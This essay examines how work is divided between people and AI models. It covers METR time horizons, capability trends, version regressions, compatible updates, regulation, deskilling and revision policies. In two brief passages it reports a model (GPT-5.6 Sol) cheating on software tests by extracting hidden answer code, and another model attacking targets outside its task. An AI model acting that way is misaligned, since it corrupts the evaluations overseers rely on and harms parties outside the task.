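The chess record and the meta-analyses support the blunt rule of removing the person once the machine is better alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that if people improve only by following a more accurate AI, it is unclear why they should take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside.

One reply is that researchers have mostly tested a poor form of cooperation, in which the person and the machine both do the whole task and the person makes the final decision. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that divided the task into parts had better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two, although these experiments also differed in other ways. Don Norman, whom Collins quotes, describes a person with a calculator as a perfect collaboration, because the person decides what the problem is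 and the calculator does the sums. With the work divided this way, the person doesn't have to judge whether to overrule the calculator.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that deferral would usually work best for the radiologists they studied. Most cases would go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to both.

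Machines may also help people judge between answers. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which two models argued for opposing answers in front of a judge who lacked some of the information. The debates raised the accuracy of the weaker judges from 60% to 88%. The gains shrank or disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

The other reply is that accuracy is not the only goal. In the Swedish mammography trial, the combination cut the number of readings by nearly half. When machine time is scarce, comparative advantage can make a slower person worth employing, and accountability or a patient's wishes may require a person however accurate the machine is. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a pharmacist who stops one fatal dose but needlessly changes three harmless ones lowers it despite saving a life.

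These goals need measuring as much as accuracy does. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. An employer who keeps pairing a person with a machine because the work feels faster may be losing time.

The case for withdrawing the weaker party is strong when it reviews and can overrule every answer of the stronger one, has no information of its own, and has no goal except accuracy. In other arrangements, a designer can test whether the weaker party should withdraw. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases with known outcomes, on which a model is 90% accurate and a doctor 85%. They disagree on 220 cases, and the model is right on 135 of those. The hospital can show the doctor both answers and count how many of the 220 she then gets right. If she gets 160 right, the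 pair is 92.5% accurate overall, and she should keep making the final decision. If she gets 110 right, the pair is 87.5% accurate, and the hospital would do better to give her the cases the model handles badly or a different part of the work.

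## How far capabilities move between model releases

A hospital that tests a model and a doctor on 1,000 past cases learns how to divide the work between that doctor and that version of the model. Developers release new versions every few months, so the hospital needs to know how soon its results will be out of date.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how fast models improve is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

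1. Specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any length of task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

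For a task of length *t*, the curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ],

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on each one varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

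In January, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table combines these results with METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and with figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information on METR's newest and longest tasks.

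| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
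| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The January values for recent models are somewhat too high. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its calculations lowered these values by up to 20%.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the set of tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
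|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

After one year, the fastest and slowest rates therefore give results that differ by a factor of almost five. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, expected the fast pace to end in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, and expected growth to slow once this took up a sizable share of developers' computing. The latest doubling time Faisal reports is 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

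Progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of internal data at Anthropic, where models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR thought using AI to develop AI explained most of this. But the index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion.

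The doubling times are more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If all tasks take people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

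*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal proportional increases in time horizon do not represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range, so the early part of the series exaggerates how much the models improved.

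### The longest tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. Only five of those tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, METR cannot tell at what task length its success rate would start to fall. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In METR's timed trials, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of most long tasks are estimates.

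GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) reported in June that in one task the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should help with the ceiling on what the tests can measure, but Astra's figure of a working week is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

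### One model, two horizons

The required success rate can matter more than the choice of model. On the older 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. An office that needs an 80% success rate would have seen almost no change in the work it could hand over.

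Part of the contrast may come from the curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and determines both the 50% and 80% horizons. Solving a few more very long tasks flattens the curve, and METR (2026) points out that this can lower the 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 may therefore have been better at short tasks than its 80% horizon of 27 minutes suggests. The 80% horizon later rose quickly too, reaching about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. Many workplaces would need a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

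### Changes of lead on Epoch's index

METR's main series covers software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / [1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))],

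where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests.

The lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks between changes. The steps were small. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate of progress since late 2024 as 14 points a year, or about two points every seven weeks. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a five-point gain went with a doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample. At that rate, a typical change of lead would lengthen the tasks a model can do with 80% reliability by about 30%.

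The index gives each model a single ability score, so it doesn't show where the gains are. If an old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and a new one gets 850, the new model may have fixed 50 cases and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 70. If it broke 70, anyone whose work consists mostly of those cases is worse off.

### Regressions

A regression is a task that an earlier version of a model did correctly and a newer one gets wrong. Regressions became widely known through *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

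Arvind Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, even if neither could test whether a number was prime. The newer version had also begun to put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running unedited even if the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that this did not mean it had lost an ability.

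The critics were right about the first test, but when Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Formatting marks that suddenly appear in the model's output can also cause problems for a company whose software runs the model's programs automatically, even if the code is good.

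Newer work compares versions item by item. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues gave old and new versions of language models the same additional training for a task, then looked for "negative flips", answers that went from right to wrong, and found them across a range of tasks and models. Extra training to keep the new version compatible with the old one removed up to 40% of these flips, for example between Llama 1 and Llama 2. A newer model can also behave worse than an older one. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

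Testing each version only once exaggerates the number of regressions. Suppose both versions have a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. On average, the old version will succeed and the new one fail on 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 tasks, even though their success rates are the same. The tasks on which GPT-5 had mixed results would produce such false regressions, so testers need to run each version several times to find the real ones.

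### Software, price and permission

The boundary between human and machine work can also move while the model stays the same. When METR changed its testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the older tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. OpenAI's change of settings had a larger effect, nearly tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that progress increasingly comes from systems that combine models with tools and environments, so such changes are likely to matter more.

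The boundary between what people and machines do better also depends on price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. An agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested this on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which a 1% speedup took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. Six models had horizons ranging from zero to $3,300. If an agent became cheaper to run, its horizon would rise without any gain in ability.

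What a model can do for a user also depends on access, which can be granted or withdrawn overnight. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that the US government was blocking Anthropic's recently released Mythos 5, so an office without access could not benefit from its abilities. Developers also withdraw old models. METR could not retest some of them in January because they were no longer publicly available, and a company that relied on one would have had to switch even if the replacement was worse at the company's particular task.

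### Does every release move the boundary?

In real work, progress has been fast on some tasks and slow on others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which implies that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. But success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

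Naam argues from these data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real work, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google's. The horizon predicted from Epoch's index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of the gap comes from the human times, since METR's specialists are new to each project and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. At least a threefold gap remains, which fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

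Models have improved least at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the speed contest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Several releases later, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1% and 1.5%, though a person would have needed about 24 hours to gain 1.5%.

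An entry such as "people are better at fixing a bug that takes an hour" could go out of date within months, while "people are better at choosing which test to build" remained true for every model METR tried. A new release doesn't necessarily move every boundary, and a boundary that has held through several releases may not hold through the next.

Employers have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. Firms were slower to adopt it. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, while the best 50% horizon grew about sixtyfold over roughly the same period. The share has risen since, but it counts a firm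 that drafts one advertisement with AI the same as a firm that uses it throughout its business.

Slow adoption preserves a division of work between people and machines only where nobody uses a model yet. A firm that already sends its invoices to an online model may get a new version without choosing to, and its staff may first notice the change when an invoice goes wrong.

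## Revising the division of work when the model changes

An office that sends its invoices to an online model should decide in advance what to do when the model changes. A new version may handle invoices that staff have been processing themselves, and it may fail on others that they stopped checking months ago. The office can keep the old version if the developer still offers it, adopt the new one with the same division of work, or adopt the new one and change the division.

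Such a revision differs from dynamic function allocation, which shifts work between a person and a machine during the working day. *Intuitive interaction flow* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes early versions in which the system steps in when the operator has more information to process than they can manage. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) likewise uses measurements of mental workload to trigger assistance. An air traffic controller's software might take over routine messages in a busy hour and return them afterwards. The controller's workload has changed, but the software is as good at handling the messages as it was before. An update may make the software better or worse at handling them.

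### The steps of a revision

For the invoice office, a revision could go as follows:

1. The office watches for triggers. These include a new version, a new price, a change in the surrounding software, a retirement notice, and a rise in the number of corrections staff have to make.
2. Staff run the old and new versions several times on the same saved invoices and compare them invoice by invoice. They also test people working with the new version, since its score alone doesn't show what the two achieve together.
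3. A named manager decides, after hearing from the people who correct the model's mistakes. Work that people do because someone must answer for it stays with them, whatever the new score.
4. The office moves the work gradually. The new version might start with one invoice in ten while staff check every result.
5. Before the move, the manager sets an error rate at which the work will go back. The office keeps the old instructions, access to the old version if it can, and enough people who can still do the work.

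Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, propose a similar cycle for choosing the initial division of work. Designers find where the goals of people and system conflict (for example, less effort for staff and more accurate results). They then map the task, choose measures for both goals and compare several configurations with different amounts of automation. An office that keeps the configurations it rejected can try them again with a new version of the model.

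The retest has to be large enough to find rare failures. If a new version fails on one in 50 of the cases the old version got right, a random sample of 100 of those cases has a 13% chance of including no failures. With a sample of 200, the chance falls to about 2%.

Staff also need time to learn how to use the new version. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing instructions for an image model. People with the newer model, DALL-E 3, came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 instructions on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their instructions. A retest that reuses the old instructions may therefore miss much of what the new version can do.

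### Why a more accurate model can make the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019, a short version of their *Updates in Human-AI Teams*) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. In 1,000 cases, the software's errors fall from 50 to 20. But if the doctor used to catch 45 of the 50 and now catches none of the 20, the errors that affect patients rise from 5 to 20.

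The researchers tested this effect in an online game in which players worked with an AI called Marvin to decide whether box-like objects were defective. The right answers were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every blue square. Players could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average.

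Each game had 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, its errors stayed on the same kinds of objects. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which did introduce new errors. Compatible updates improved the players' results, but players with the incompatible update did worse than if Marvin had not changed.

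The same update might have been worthwhile with a milder penalty. At 85% accuracy, Marvin is right on about four more of the remaining 75 objects, which is worth at most 15 cents to a player who always knows when to trust it, while accepting a single wrong answer costs 16 cents. Players' results also levelled off again as they learned the new errors, so part of the harm is temporary.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score:

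*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

The score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update raises the number of right answers from 800 to 850 in 1,000. If the new version still gets all of the original 800 right, the score is 1. If it gets 70 of them wrong, the score is 730/800, or about 0.91.

They also define compatibility for an individual user, counting only the cases where that user trusts the model. A new error is harmless if the user checks that kind of case anyway, so when the invoice office retests, it should look hardest at the invoices staff accept unchecked.

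Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. The researchers trained classifiers to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every classifier better, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. A commercial model would rarely start from 200 examples, so its updates may be less disruptive.

To reduce new errors, a developer can change what training minimizes from the usual error *L* to

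*L* + λ*D*,

where *D* equals *L* on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. A larger λ gives a more compatible update, but eventually at the expense of accuracy. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy.

Different users rely on a model for different cases, so an update may suit some users better than others. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored the training objective to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

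### Follow-up work on language models

*MUSCLE* applied this idea to language models through compatibility training, which cut new errors in summarizing by 27%. An office that rents a model usually can't train it this way, but it might keep both the old and new versions and send the riskiest cases to the old one.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested that approach on fairly small models that anyone can download. To predict when a new version would produce a regression, they tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions differed in the probabilities they gave to the same text. No signal was best for every task and update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and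 programming.

The old version's low confidence predicted the new errors fairly well on multiple-choice questions but little better than chance on one of the programming tests. An office therefore can't limit its retest to cases it already considers difficult.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version in three tests. This fixed some new errors but also lost correct answers from the new version. Only one test showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of its 164 programming problems, and the researchers chose the signal after seeing the results. The method also requires access to a model's internal calculations and an old version that still runs.

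Sheng and Lu did not test people, but other work suggests that users adjust slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as far as the evidence warranted. If the evidence should lower a clerk's estimate from 90% to 70%, the clerk would lower it to 80%. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that even a simple notice of an update can help people regain trust after a failure. The invoice office should tell staff about the update and show them examples of the new errors, because they can't tell from a notice alone which invoices to check.

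### When a revision pays for itself

Let *g* be the staff-hours a new division saves per working day, *D* the number of working days until the next release and *C* the staff-hours it takes to switch. A simple rule is to revise if

*g* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose the new division of work saves an office 2 hours a day, and switching takes 150 hours for new instructions, software changes and training. The office needs 75 working days to recover those hours. If the next release comes after 60 working days, the office has a net loss of 30 hours, compared with a net saving of 90 hours if it comes after 120.

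The office should measure the saving against the division it currently uses. If it skips this release and the next one would save another 2 hours a day, switching at that point would save 4 hours a day. Sixty days would be enough to recover the 150 hours.

The rule also needs to allow for a regression. Let *r* be the chance that the new version turns out worse on the office's invoices, *F* the hours of work lost before anyone notices, and *B* the hours needed to move the work back. The office should then revise if

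(1 − *r*) × *gD* − *r*(*F* + *B*) > *C*.

With 120 days until the next release, *F* = 50 and *B* = 60, switching saves time on average only if the chance of a regression is below about 26%. At 30%, the office would lose 15 hours on average.

A test that takes 15 hours and always finds a regression before the switch can change that result, because the office avoids both the damage and the wasted 150 hours. At a 30% chance of a regression, the office would then gain 48 hours on average. It would still gain 22 if the test missed a third of regressions.

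The formula includes only staff time, so a hospital would also have to add harm to patients. It also applies only if the office can keep the old version. If the developer withdraws that version, the office has to spend time switching anyway, and only has to decide which division of work to use with the replacement.

### What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to submit a change for review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to propose future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI asks for three parts:

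- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set criteria and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Changes made under a plan must keep the device's intended use. A plan could cover retraining mammography software on images from a new scanner. If the software currently assists radiologists, allowing it to clear women without a radiologist would very probably require a new application.

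The plan covers the human role only indirectly. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they will inform users of changes, but the hospital decides how many radiologists read each mammogram and whether to retest those radiologists with the new version.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems, which include those for recruitment, will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system is on the market or in use, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count.

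The Act deals more directly with the human role because it requires effective human oversight. An unplanned update that left recruiters unable to interpret the system's output could therefore be a substantial modification. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

But the definition covers only changes to the system itself. An employer that halves the number of recruiters checking its recruitment software, without changing the software, has not modified the system, although it may breach its duty to provide oversight. Ordinary invoice processing would generally fall outside both sets of rules, so the office has to set its own rules.

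### Why moving work back is hard

A plan to move work back to people assumes that they can still do it. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) draws on the "ironies of automation" described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. One is that operators must take over when a system fails, although they may have lost the skill to do so by relying on it.

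Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after it.

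| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found one fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop in adenomas per colonoscopy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071), and the figure for advanced adenomas hardly changed. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

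The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes could have caused the decline in their performance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, notes that the study covered only one AI system and says stronger claims would need randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work both with and without AI.

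According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the decline was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance may explain part of that pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate over three months would tend to have a lower one afterward anyway.

Restoring the doctors' performance might take months of practice if they lost skill, but only a reminder if they changed their habits. In either case, doctors find adenomas in fewer patients on days when the software is unavailable. Doctors did about 47% of the colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so if using AI caused the decline, regular practice without AI did not prevent it.

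The finding also complicates the next comparison between people and machines. If people do worse without the software because they have come to rely on it, a test will make the software look more useful than it was when they started using it. A clinic should therefore keep measurements of its doctors' performance from before it introduces AI, so that it can later tell an improvement in the software from a decline in the doctors.

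Moving work back to an older model can also be impossible. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, giving users about two weeks' notice. An office that needed 150 staff-hours to switch would have had to assign two people full-time for both weeks. A suspension may come with no notice, as when the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 in mid-2026. An office that had dismissed its invoice clerks could not rehire and train replacements that quickly.

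### Three policies for revision

An office can revise its division of work at every release, on a fixed schedule, or only when a new version passes set tests. Suppose there are four releases in 240 working days, one every 60 days starting on the first day. Each would save another 2 hours a day, and every switch takes 150 hours. Under the fixed schedule, the office switches at the second and fourth releases. Under the testing policy, it spends 15 hours testing each release and switches only if the test finds no regression and it expects to save more hours before the next release than the switch takes.

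The table also shows that if the fourth release is a regression, an office that adopts it loses 50 hours of work and spends 60 moving back to its previous version. The tests are assumed to catch the problem.

| Policy | Net hours saved if every release helps | Net hours saved if the fourth is a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 600 | 370 |
| Every second release | 660 | 310 |
| Only when tests are passed | 600 | 510 |

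The fixed schedule does best when every release helps, because it needs only two switches and no tests, but testing does best if the last release is a regression. If a switch took only 60 hours and every release helped, revising at every release would save the most time, 960 hours. A company that drafts product descriptions may be close to that case, since switching takes little time and someone will probably notice a bad result.

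Where errors are serious or hard to notice, as in a hospital, it is better to revise the division of work only when a new version passes set tests. But the office should set a date by which it will review the division even if no version has passed. Otherwise an outdated test could keep work with people, or with an old model, for years. The office should also add new cases to the tests regularly, because the invoices change.

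All three policies can fail if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. The office also needs to know which invoices can wait, which can go to another model that has already passed tests on them, and who can process the rest by hand.
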